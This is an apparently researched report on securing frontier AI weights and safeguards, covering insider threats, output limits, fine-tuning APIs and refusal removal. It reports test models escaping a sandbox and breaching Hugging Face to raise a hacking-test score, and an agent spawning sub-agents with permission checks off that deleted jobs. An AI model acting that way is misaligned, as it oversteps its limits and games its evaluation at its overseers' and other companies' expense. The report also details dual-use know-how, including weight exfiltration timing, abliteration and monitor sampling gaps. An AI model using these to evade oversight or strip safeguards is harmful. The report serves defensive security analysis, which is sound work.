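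Internal versions can be more capable than anything the public has used. TechCentral.ie reported that in July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol alongside "an even more capable pre-release model". According to This Week in Startups' newsletter *in your hugging face*, OpenAI had turned down the models' safety guardrails for the test. Anyone who stole those versions would have had more capable models with weaker safeguards than the released model's safety case described.

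These copies also tend to be in places that are harder to defend. RAND considers five environments where a company has to protect its weights: training, research, internal use, the public API, and customers' own premises. Researchers need to change weights and run experiments on them, which is hard to do on a locked-down server. In the second breach at Fireworks, the intruders got into development machines, where one would expect to find unfinished weights.

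RAND already wants companies at SL2 to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of controlled and monitored systems. A developer could show this in a safety case with an inventory that records where each checkpoint is, which safeguards it has and who can access it. The claim about theft should then be about the least protected copy that is still dangerous. Deleting old checkpoints makes the claim easier to support but hinders some research.

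### Limits on outbound data

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, whereas the answers it sends to users are mostly short pieces of text. A company can use this difference by limiting how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights. If the weights have size *S* and a thief can send out data at rate *r*, the theft takes

*T* = *S*/*r*

Suppose, for illustration, that the weights take up 2 terabytes and the data centre has an ordinary connection of 10 gigabits per second, or 1.25 gigabytes per second. A thief who could use the whole connection would copy them all in about 27 minutes, probably before anyone had looked into an alarm.

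Suppose the company's customers never receive more than a million tokens (word fragments) per second in total. At four bytes per token, that is 4 megabytes per second, so the company caps outgoing data at that rate. A thief who took over all of this traffic would need nearly six days to copy the weights out, and customers would notice at once that they were getting no answers. A thief who used only 1% of it to stay hidden would need about 19 months.

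A thief can shorten the time needed to steal the weights by compressing them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that weights can be compressed enough to raise the risk of theft. In the example, shrinking the file to a quarter of its size would cut the time from 19 months to just under five. Growth in the company's customer base would also shorten it, because ten times as many customers would require a limit ten times as high.

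The thief could also hide pieces of the weights inside normal-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model would have produced the outgoing answers. The aim is to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours, which would help a developer move from SL3 to SL4.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about output limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disrupt it. Both sides may be right, depending on the machine. A server that only answers customers has predictable traffic. Researchers move large files all day, and any limit that allowed this would also let a thief work quickly. So the limits probably work best for the released model and worst for the checkpoints that lack safeguards.

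They also don't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. An intruder who controls the software that enforces a limit can switch the limit off, which is why the SL4 benchmark requires enforcement in hardware. The method is attractive for a safety case because, if somebody is watching, it gives the company time to catch attackers who get in, so it doesn't depend on keeping every attacker out.

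### Has AI made the 2024 estimates too low?

RAND warned in 2024 that it might be underestimating attackers, because they could have methods its experts didn't know about and the most advanced attacks often stay secret. Since then, AI systems have become capable hackers. According to The Next Web, Mythos found thousands of zero-days in testing, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked it to find serious flaws overnight and had working attacks by morning.

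In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the models had first escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. During the break-in they took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. TechCentral.ie reported that they used zero-days both to reach the internet and to get into Hugging Face. The models were looking for information that would raise their score on a hacking test.

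The scale still works in this case because RAND defines each level by comparison with a team of people, and the definition takes precedence over the label. A lone hacker whose AI agents do the work of ten experienced professionals counts as an OC3 attacker, even on a budget of $5,000. The list of who belongs at each level is probably out of date. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect the techniques behind AI models, reprinted the 2024 definitions unchanged. Its examples of OC2 attackers still include "many individual professional hackers", some of whom may now belong at OC3.

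AI has probably changed the estimates most for less capable attackers and for digital attacks. The most capable states already had stocks of zero-days, so cheaper ones matter less to them. A small group that could never have afforded one gains much more. RAND mentions $500,000 as a possible price for a single attack against the Chrome browser, fifty times the whole OC2 budget. AI is less obviously useful for bribing an employee or getting past guards. The experts had agreed most closely about digital attacks and less capable attackers, so the estimates that looked most reliable in 2024 now most need checking.

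Defenders have the same tools. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Comments on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) quote the company as saying it used an open-weight model on its own machines to analyse the July attack. Patching leaves attackers fewer flaws to exploit, but it protects only companies that install the patches before attackers use the flaws. The Hugging Face intrusion is also limited as evidence about weight theft, because the models had OpenAI's resources behind them and did not have to get terabytes of data out of a leading developer's data centre.

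A developer can test whether its estimates are out of date. The SL3 benchmark already calls for an elite outside team to attack the company's systems, with substantial funding and access to the design and code. The developer could give that team its most capable hacking models, with safeguards off, and report how close the team got to the weights. If the safety case relies on an attack exercise from before such models existed, a reviewer should ask for a new exercise before accepting the claimed security level.

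## Insiders and internal tools

An insider can misuse a model without stealing its weights. An employee might query a helpful-only model on the company's own machines, or edit the released model's activations so that it stops refusing. Limits on outbound data do not prevent this, because the weights never leave the data centre. A hundred answers of 2,000 tokens each come to less than a megabyte of text, and the employee could photograph them on a screen.

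Insiders can also change the model that everyone else uses, for example by training a hidden behaviour into it. But they depend on the company's machines, and the company knows who they are, can record what they do and can cut off their access, none of which is possible with a stolen copy. So a safety case can still rely on external safeguards against insiders, provided the company applies those safeguards to internal use.

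### Who counts as an insider

| Insider | Typical access | Why ordinary controls may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Careless employee | Internal models and agents | A background check has no bad intent to find |
| Malicious employee with ordinary access | Internal models, through approved tools | Misuse can look like normal work |
| Privileged engineer | Weights, training runs or the machines that process them | May be able to switch off the monitoring |
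| Employee working for a state | Any of the above | Has expert help and can wait for years |
| Contractor | Whatever the developer's platform allows | Another company did the vetting |
| Senior executive | Whatever staff can be told to hand over | The people enforcing the rules report to the executive |

Insider carelessness has already caused trouble at Anthropic. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading for security professionals of the company's second Risk Report on the dangers its models pose, describes one incident. An employee whose AI use was not being logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed only because the jobs were gone. It has since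 added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but it still does not monitor all employees.

An employee with ordinary access may have a better model than any customer. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not plan to release an internal model, called Model 2, that appears to be more powerful than its Mythos models. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily. The model has not been through the full set of tests Anthropic runs before a release.

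Contractors are the only group with an easily found 2026 headcount. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people who rate and test models for Anthropic had access without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of those vendors. A few contractors also exploited a flaw to get an API key for Mythos Preview, possibly in the same incident as a Discord group's access to that model.

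These contractors could only send prompts, so they were not white-box attackers. But a safety case that assumed the classifiers were always on would have been wrong for 50,000 people. Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (2026), published that February, had not treated the contractors' platforms as a source of risk.

Comparable figures for weights and helpful-only models are much harder to find. Anthropic assessed a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals in its February report, which shows that it works with such models. A developer's inventory of checkpoints should therefore list how many people can use each of these models, how many can edit activations or start training runs, and how many can reach the weights. If those numbers are too sensitive to publish, an outside reviewer could check them privately.

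### What Anthropic left out in 2025

The ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It covers "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process model weights. It leaves out "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time, and insiders whom a state has compromised.

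The names "sophisticated" and "basic" are misleading because the definitions depend on access, not skill. An engineer who can request access to the weights counts as sophisticated even with little technical skill. The scope of "access to systems" is also unclear, and a broad reading could include a cloud provider's technicians.

Before version 2.2, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic called the revision minor, but it meant that the standard no longer had to stop a lone engineer with access to the weights. The revision took effect in the same month that Anthropic first applied the standard.

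Anthropic says it leaves some attackers out because further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This makes some sense for a state that already has weapons experts, but not for a lone engineer who may know a great deal about computers and nothing about viruses. That engineer is close to the novice the standard is meant to stop. A more convincing reason would be that somebody has to work on the weights and no company knows how to ensure that those people do no harm. That may well be true, but the risk would remain, and the safety case would have to include it in its total risk.

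Reviewers should not treat ASL-3 as equivalent to RAND's SL3. RAND says SL3 should probably stop insiders, while ASL-3 does not cover the insiders with the most useful access. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic still left them out as of August 2026 and said that no leading developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders and the most capable states.

Version 2.2 requires safeguards for employees' use of models as well as for customers'. But its red-teaming requirement applies only to "generally accessible systems", so it doesn't cover a helpful-only research tool. Its requirement for trusted users is more useful. If Anthropic gives them a model with reduced safeguards, it must show that other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, provide equivalent assurance. A developer could apply the same test to its own researchers' tools.

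### Guarding against the chief executive

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, goes much further for the most capable models. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" would not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. The argument should cover the chief executive, the most privileged engineers, unauthorised changes to models, and internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product.

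The recommendation applies to AI that could dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. At that point it makes sense to include the chief executive among the potential attackers. An executive who wanted to misuse a laboratory today would need many employees to go along, and some might refuse or tell someone. A model that can do those employees' work removes that protection.

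However, this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. Its own plan is an "eyes on everything" system that would log all critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and models. That could catch a malicious engineer, but perhaps not in time to stop them.

The recommendation may also come too late for biological weapons. Anthropic's working trigger for it is a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. The Next Web reported that in August 2026 Anthropic said Claude had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. For models that could help novices make known biological weapons, version 3.0 calls only for an argument about the public product and stolen weights. That argument need not cover an employee with a helpful-only model, even though the model could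 already be dangerous in that employee's hands.

### Google's case for baseline controls

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, says that baseline controls such as background checks and access restrictions already deal effectively with insider misuse involving weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. Google plans to keep monitoring the risk but says no additional measures are needed for now.

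Google bases this on its "current assessment" of the three areas and gives no figures or test results in the framework. Still, a reasonable argument for it is that Google has far fewer employees than customers, and those employees have given their real names and have careers to lose. Someone who wants to poison a city would find it easier to jailbreak a badly protected public model than to get hired by Google. This argument weakens as internal models become more capable than public ones, and it does not cover employees who become dangerous after they are hired.

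Google requires an assessment of a model's deployment safeguards against misuse only before outsiders use it. Employees can therefore use a model that has reached a dangerous capability level before anyone has assessed those safeguards. Yet Google recommends security for the weights of such models that may include dedicated insider-risk teams. It seems to worry more about insiders taking or altering the weights than about insiders misusing the model internally. That is defensible because a stolen copy can spread to thousands of people, but a single person with a pandemic pathogen could also do enormous harm.

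Google's position puts a heavier burden of proof on a safety case than Anthropic's does. Declaring some insiders out of scope admits a gap, whereas saying that background checks are enough is a factual claim, so a reviewer can ask the developer for evidence.

### What would show that background checks are enough?

The obvious evidence is that the company has never caught an insider misusing a model. Like the lack of reported thefts, this means little if most cases would stay hidden, and even perfect detection would not settle the matter. Suppose a company has gone *T* years without discovering a case, and would have discovered any given case with probability *d*. If cases occur independently and at a steady rate, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about

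3 / (*dT*) cases per year

If a company would detect every case and has seen none in five years, the true rate could still be 0.6 a year, or one case every 20 months. If it would detect only one case in five, the true rate could be three a year.

Background checks can turn up a criminal record or a false name, but few people who might misuse a model have a history of doing so. A developer could report how often it repeats the checks and whether they cover contractors, but it would struggle to show how many dangerous people the checks keep out.

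Tests of access restrictions are more informative. Without warning the security team, a developer could ask a trusted employee from each group in the table to try to get dangerous answers out of an unprotected model. The developer would then report how many attempts succeeded, how many the team noticed and how long that took. Anthropic planned a similar exercise in 2024, in which outside experts would simulate insider attacks. The results would only cover the methods that the testers tried. Some of the testers should be employees who built the monitoring, because they know its weak points.

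DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers saw an alleged recording attempt at OpenAI as a reason to tighten controls on employees' access to sensitive information. A hidden microphone would not capture a model's weights, but it might pick up the details someone needs to get past access controls.

### What each control proves

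Two-party approval prevents anyone from reaching the weights alone. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access then expires automatically. This is good evidence that one stolen password or one angry engineer is not enough to get to the weights, as long as there is no way around the system, but in 2025 Anthropic was still working to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

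The second person also has to be willing to say no. If approvers accept every plausible request, a malicious engineer with a genuine project will get access. A developer can test this by submitting requests with poor justifications and counting how many the approvers accept. Approval also doesn't show what the engineer does after getting access, and many companies may not require it at all for helpful-only models.

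Time limits reduce the number of people with access at any one moment. If 200 engineers each have access for four hours a month, on average about one has it at a given time. That makes a stolen account less useful to an outsider. But each of the 200 could misuse the model during their four hours, which is plenty of time to ask questions, so the safety case should count all 200 as insiders.

Logging can cover what happens after approval only if someone or something reads the logs. Anthropic's monitors check all of some kinds of internal agent traffic, but only 0.2% of certain other traffic that involves tools and about 0.02% of the rest, according to ai.rud.is. If an insider makes 100 requests, the chance that the monitors check at least one is about 18% at the 0.2% rate and 2% at the 0.02% rate. They would still have to recognise the request as misuse. Anthropic seems to have built these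 monitors mainly to catch misbehaving models, and it may watch its employees in other ways. But a safety case that cites "monitoring" should give the rate for the tools an insider would use.

Outside testing helps here too. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has patched. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, the blogger thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice serious problems. thezvi cites 141,006 cases in which models under test had internet access by mistake, which Anthropic discovered only in a later review.

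Compartmentalizing access limits how much one person can reach. In 2024 Anthropic planned several clearance levels, separate permissions for each role, and research tools that work without direct access to the weights. These measures make theft harder but do less to prevent misuse on the company's own systems, because a tool that hides the weights may still let a researcher switch off refusals. Companies should therefore restrict who can use each unprotected model as well as who can open its files.

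Rules on internal use do not physically stop anyone, but they help monitors know what to look for. This matters because safety researchers ask models dangerous questions as part of their jobs. The Next Web reported that Anthropic searched its contractors' conversations for biological misuse and flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

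Yet Anthropic thought a red-teaming job would have been a good way for an attacker to get access. Each red-teaming conversation had only about an 8% chance of being read. Anthropic's main reassurance was that most conversations were short, while serious help with a weapon would probably take weeks. If red-teamers had to register each exercise in advance, reviewers could search for misuse more easily by starting with conversations that match no registered exercise.

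None of these controls works well against a chief executive who can replace the approvers, rewrite the rules and decide who reads the logs. Someone the executive cannot dismiss, such as an independent board member or an outside auditor, would have to receive the alerts and be able to block access. A developer without this safeguard should state in its safety case that it is trusting its chief executive.

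## Fine-tuning APIs

Some people outside the company can also change a closed model, because the developer sells them access to a fine-tuning API. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning through such APIs weakened the refusals of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, which are all now old models.

### What the customer controls

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer uploads prompts and the answers the model should learn to give. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes settings such as the number of passes through the data and the size of each training step. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a reward function that scores the model's answers. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement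 learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* explains that the training gradually makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the simplified layer from the start of the report, fine-tuning changes the calculation to

*h* = *f*((*W* + Δ*W*)*x* + *b*)

The customer's data determine Δ*W*, but the customer sees neither *W* nor Δ*W*. Google uses adapters, small sets of extra numbers that work alongside the original weights. In a common design, if *W* has *d* rows and *d* columns, an adapter of size *r* needs 2*dr* numbers instead of *d*². With *d* = 10,000 and *r* = 8, that is 160,000 numbers instead of 100 million. A host can therefore run many customers' versions on top of one copy of the original with little extra memory.

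The host still runs the training, stores the tuned model and answers every request, so its external safeguards can stay in place. Customers also cannot edit the activations, so their white-box access is only partial.

### Which models can customers train?

Customers can mostly train older or smaller models. The entries for Microsoft and Amazon in this table date from mid-2026.

| Developer and host | Models | Who can train them |
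|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on its own API | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Existing customers who recently used a tuned model |
| OpenAI, through Microsoft | GPT-5 and o4-mini, by reinforcement | By invitation for GPT-5; generally available for o4-mini |
| Google, on its own cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite | Generally available |
| Anthropic, through Amazon | Claude 3 Haiku | Amazon's cloud customers |

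OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never run one, and on 2 July it stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Nobody will be able to start a job from 6 January 2027. On 14 January 2027 OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 and the versions customers have trained from it, though it may let some developers pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model.

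Google Cloud made supervised fine-tuning generally available for three Gemini 3 models on 19 October 2026 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Gemini 3.8 Flash is still the default model in CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and fixing software flaws, so customers can fine-tune a model that Google considers good enough for security work. The notes up to 23 November announce no fine-tuning for Gemini 4.

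Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide lists GPT-5 as invitation-only, an arrangement Microsoft introduced in May 2026. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024.

For many of the newest models, then, a developer may be able to argue simply that no customer can train them. A reviewer should check that claim against every company that hosts the model. In February 2026, Microsoft extended GPT-4o fine-tuning for its current customers and advertised its platform as the only one to offer it (davevoutila (2026), in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). A safety case that described only OpenAI's own API would have missed those customers.

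The terms can also change quickly. In June 2026 a Google customer posted an *Allowlist request* on the company's forum, asking for permission to fine-tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which the customer understood to be restricted during its preview. Four months later fine-tuning was generally available for that model. A safety case written in June that relied on Google approving each customer would have been out of date by November.

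### The footnote in Anthropic's standard

The ASL-3 deployment standard in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy requires red-teaming to show that attackers "with realistic access levels and resources" are highly unlikely to get consistent help towards a catastrophe from any generally accessible system. In a footnote, Anthropic adds an exception: it "may be difficult or impossible" for a model to pass these tests if the company releases the weights or gives untrusted users "unmoderated fine-tuning access", because fine-tuning probably makes safeguards easy to bypass or remove.

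The footnote mentions one kind of API customer alongside someone who has downloaded the weights. The host can still ban the customer, but a customer whose tuned model no longer refuses might get a lot of help with a weapon before the host notices.

The words "untrusted" and "unmoderated" matter because they describe the terms of the service. Suppose a red team spends months attacking a model through ordinary accounts and fails, and the company then lets any paying customer fine-tune it. That commercial decision makes the safety case unsound, even though the original weights, classifiers and test report are unchanged, because the red team tested the model without the fine-tuning access that attackers now have.

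The developer should therefore write the terms of fine-tuning access into the safety case as claims: who may train the model, what data they may use, and what has to happen before they can use the result. Anyone who wants to relax a term would then have to revise the safety case first. Anthropic's standard also requires the company to document how models meet the standard's criteria in a partner's environment. This would matter if Anthropic ever offered fine-tuning of an ASL-3 model through Amazon, as it did with the much less capable Claude 3 Haiku.

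The footnote uses the word "may", so a developer that vets its customers and moderates their training could still pass the tests, but it would have to show that those controls work.

### What each of the host's controls can miss

The first control is customer vetting. Anthropic already vets customers who want exemptions from some of its classifiers, checking that the organisation is legitimate, has basic security measures and has followed the usage policy. A host could run the same checks on fine-tuning customers. But these checks cover the organisation, and the person who starts the training job may be a malicious employee or someone using a stolen password. OpenAI's cut-off for new customers is a poor substitute for vetting, because past use of the service is weak evidence of good intentions.

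Next, the host can screen the training data. Microsoft checks it automatically, and if it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories, such as violence or self-harm. Screening should stop careless customers and crude attempts, but it can miss data that look harmless. A policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) found that a small amount of data that moderation tools did not flag could still weaken a model's refusals.

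Reinforcement fine-tuning is harder to screen because the customer doesn't have to supply answers. What the model learns depends on the reward function, which on Microsoft's service can be a program the customer wrote. A host that reads only the prompts could miss what the training encourages. Failure messages help honest customers correct their data but also give dishonest ones feedback, so the host should investigate accounts that fail repeatedly.

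After training, the host can test the tuned model before the customer can use it. OpenAI scores each tuned model in 13 categories and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. The categories include hate, harassment, sexual content, self-harm and violence. None of the 13 is specifically about biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyber attacks, although "illicit", which covers instructions for illegal acts, presumably overlaps with all three. A pass is therefore weak evidence that the model still refuses the requests that matter most to a safety case. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations, which is sensible advice for honest businesses but does not protect against attackers.

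The tests must also cover everything the customer can use. OpenAI saves a checkpoint after each pass through the training data and makes the last three available. Google gives intermediate checkpoints their own endpoints, so customers can send requests to them directly. A developer should show that every usable checkpoint passed the tests, because an earlier one may behave differently from the final version.

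Dataset screening and model testing may miss the same attacks. Suppose the screening misses 10% of harmful datasets, and the test misses 10% of the harmful models that result. If the misses are independent, only 1% get through both. But if the host uses similar classifiers for both, the test may miss the same cases as the screening, and up to 10% get through. A developer that multiplies the two miss rates therefore has to measure the test's rate on jobs that passed the screening.

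External safeguards are the most useful of these controls because they don't depend on what the customer did to the weights. Murphy and colleagues concluded that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped the attacks they used on closed models in 2025, and complained that developers barely seemed to be trying. They also wrote that nobody knew how to guarantee safety against more sophisticated attacks.

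Filters protect only against the dangers they are designed to detect. Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers, for example, covered only biological weapons when Anthropic introduced them in 2025. Protection against other dangers would have depended more on a fine-tuned model's refusals, which fine-tuning weakens. A classifier may also work less well on a fine-tuned model if its developers tested it only on the original model's answers, because fine-tuning can change the form of answers as well as their content. A vetted customer who has both a fine-tuned model and an exemption from the classifiers may face neither effective refusals nor filtering, so a safety case should treat that customer like an employee with a helpful-only model.

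The last controls are monitoring and withdrawal. Anthropic runs monitors after the fact that are slower but more accurate than its live classifiers. They cannot intervene immediately, and they depend on how long Anthropic may keep the data. Monitoring is harder when a customer builds a product on the tuned model, because thousands of strangers may then use it through one account. In November 2026 Google Cloud added labels that let such a customer pass on an anonymised identifier for each user, so that Google can trace a violation to one person. The customer has to add the labels, however, and one with something to hide could omit or invent them.

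A host can also withdraw a tuned model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but allows less when there is a safety concern. Withdrawal does not recover answers the customer has already received. It may also be incomplete, because Google Cloud lets customers use one tuned model as the starting point for the next. Before a host can claim to have withdrawn a harmful version, it needs records that let it find every later model trained from that version.

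### Evidence from tuned models

Most safety evidence is about the model as the developer trained it. When a developer offers fine-tuning, some customers use a different model, so the safety case also needs results from fine-tuned models.

The most direct way to test the controls on a fine-tuning API is to let the red team buy the service. Testers would sign up under the same terms as a customer, try to train a version of the model that helps with dangerous requests, and try to use it. The developer would report how many jobs they started and how many got past each control. It should also report how helpful the resulting models were, because training that removes refusals may damage a model's abilities, and a model that answers everything badly is less dangerous.

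These results can go into the risk estimate that Clymer and colleagues worked out for their imaginary developer. Their *E*(*r*) is the time it takes to get *r* requests past the safeguards of the original model. An attacker who can also fine-tune will choose the quicker route, so the developer should use

min[*E*(*r*), *F* + *X*(*r*)]

where *F* is the time it takes to get a tuned model approved and *X*(*r*) is the time it then takes to get *r* requests past the external safeguards alone. In the example from earlier in the report, a novice needed 60 days to evade the safeguards for 100 answers, in addition to 20 days of ordinary use. Suppose that getting a tuned model approved takes 10 days and evading the classifiers and bans takes another 15. The delay falls from 60 days to 25, and the novice finishes on day 45 instead of day 80. (All these numbers are made up.) Bans help more here than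 they do against ordinary jailbreaks, because a banned customer also loses the tuned model and has to spend *F* again.

The red team should repeat some tests with the external safeguards off. Otherwise the developer cannot tell whether a good result came from the model or from the classifiers, or what to expect if a classifier failed. Murphy and colleagues go further and want developers to test every model that anyone can fine-tune both before and after adding safeguards, and to assume in their risk assessments that the model will help with any request to the best of its ability.

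That assumption is too pessimistic as an estimate for a well-run service, where several external safeguards may still work. But it is a reasonable starting point, and the developer can then use evidence about each control to argue that the actual risk is lower. A control should lower the estimate only if there is evidence for it from tuned models.

Red-teamers will not try everything that customers do, so the developer should also test a sample of the models customers have trained, as far as its privacy terms allow. If it tests 300 at random and finds no harmful ones, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are harmful. With 20,000 tuned models in use, there could still be up to about 200 harmful ones.

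A developer that cannot collect this evidence could offer fine-tuning only on models that would do little harm without their safeguards. It would then be making an inability argument, which it would have to test on fine-tuned models too, because customers can use fine-tuning to teach a model new skills. The tests should include training on the kind of specialist data a capable customer might own, since that data could supply dangerous knowledge the original model lacks.

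## How easily safeguards are removed, and whether they can be made to last

Someone who steals a closed model's weights has to overcome only the model's own refusals, while a customer who fine-tunes the model must also get past the host's filters. Outsiders cannot test how well a closed model's refusals would withstand an attacker who has the weights, so nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose refusals have proved easy to remove.

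In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five that other researchers had hardened. They tried 40 variants of each method on each model and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly the model had complied. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one method, and ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90.

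These results are more worrying because the limit on lost ability means the attacker keeps most of what the model can do. Without that limit, one method cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, and a model that knows so little is not much use to an attacker, even if it agrees to everything. Training on harmless data also weakened refusals, so a thief who adapts a stolen model for an innocent purpose could weaken its safeguards by accident.

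People outside research labs routinely strip safeguards from models. Casper and colleagues write that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. In CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism reported the results of asking 27 models for help with terrorism, one question at a time and without jailbreaks. Two were stripped versions that third parties had posted for download, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals. Hadley also cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to about 1% for less than $200.

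### A thin layer over what the model knows

Refusals are fragile because developers add them after a model has learned most of what it knows. Refusal training changes when the model uses this knowledge without removing it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that describes what fine-tuning typically adds as a "wrapper" around a model's abilities, which further fine-tuning can quickly revive. An attacker therefore only has to remove the refusals and doesn't have to teach the model anything dangerous.

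Since 2024, researchers have also worked out where much of this holding back happens. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) describes the first major result, from a study of 13 chat models in which Arditi and co-authors linked refusal to a single direction in each model's activations, meaning one particular weighted sum of the numbers in *h*. When they cancelled this signal, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests but kept most of their other abilities, and adding it made the models start refusing. An attacker can cancel the signal on every run, which is an activation-level attack, or remove it permanently by editing a few parts of the weights, which is called abliteration. Abliteration needs no further training and only a single graphics processor.

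Models have more than one internal direction for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, ranging from declining to help with crimes to pointing out that a question was incomplete. Each set had its own direction, and some of the directions had little in common. Yet strengthening any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more of everything. Removing the direction for safety refusals made those refusals collapse, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. Those remaining refusals would hardly hinder an attacker seeking harmful help.

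At least one model is an exception. According to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), no single direction removes refusal from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The most successful direction that left the answers coherent undid only 4% of refusals. Another undid 88% but turned the model's output into gibberish. This is good evidence that the single-direction method fails on this model, but fine-tuning and some newer editing methods don't need a single direction. Young cites an unreviewed report in which one of these newer methods did better on the same model.

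An attacker may also benefit from having two checkpoints. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes comparing a base model with its safety-trained version and separating the part of the difference that causes refusals from the part that makes the model useful. The paper presents this as a risk for developers who publish both versions. The same risk applies to a company that stores both on the same servers, so an inventory of checkpoints should record which ones a thief could take together.

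### Tamper-resistant training

A developer can try to make refusals last by rehearsing the attack during training. The best-known method is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. It repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model and then adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack achieves less. In simplified form, TAR looks for weights *θ* that minimise

(harm after a simulated attack on *θ*) + *λ* × (loss of ordinary ability)

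where *λ* sets how much weight the developer puts on keeping the model useful. A newer method, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. It ties harmful and ordinary skills together so that an attacker who trains the model towards harm also damages its general ability.

Both methods prepare the model to resist fine-tuning, but a thief can use a different attack. Kuo, Smith and Yadav tried abliteration on three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026). The first two columns of figures show how often the model gave a harmful answer. The last shows its score on MMLU, an easier version of MMLU-Pro. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU.

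| Version of the model | Harmful answers before the attack | Harmful answers after the attack | MMLU score before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 85% | 68% |
| With SEAM | 2% | 73% | 63% |
| With TAR | 5% | 26% | 47% |

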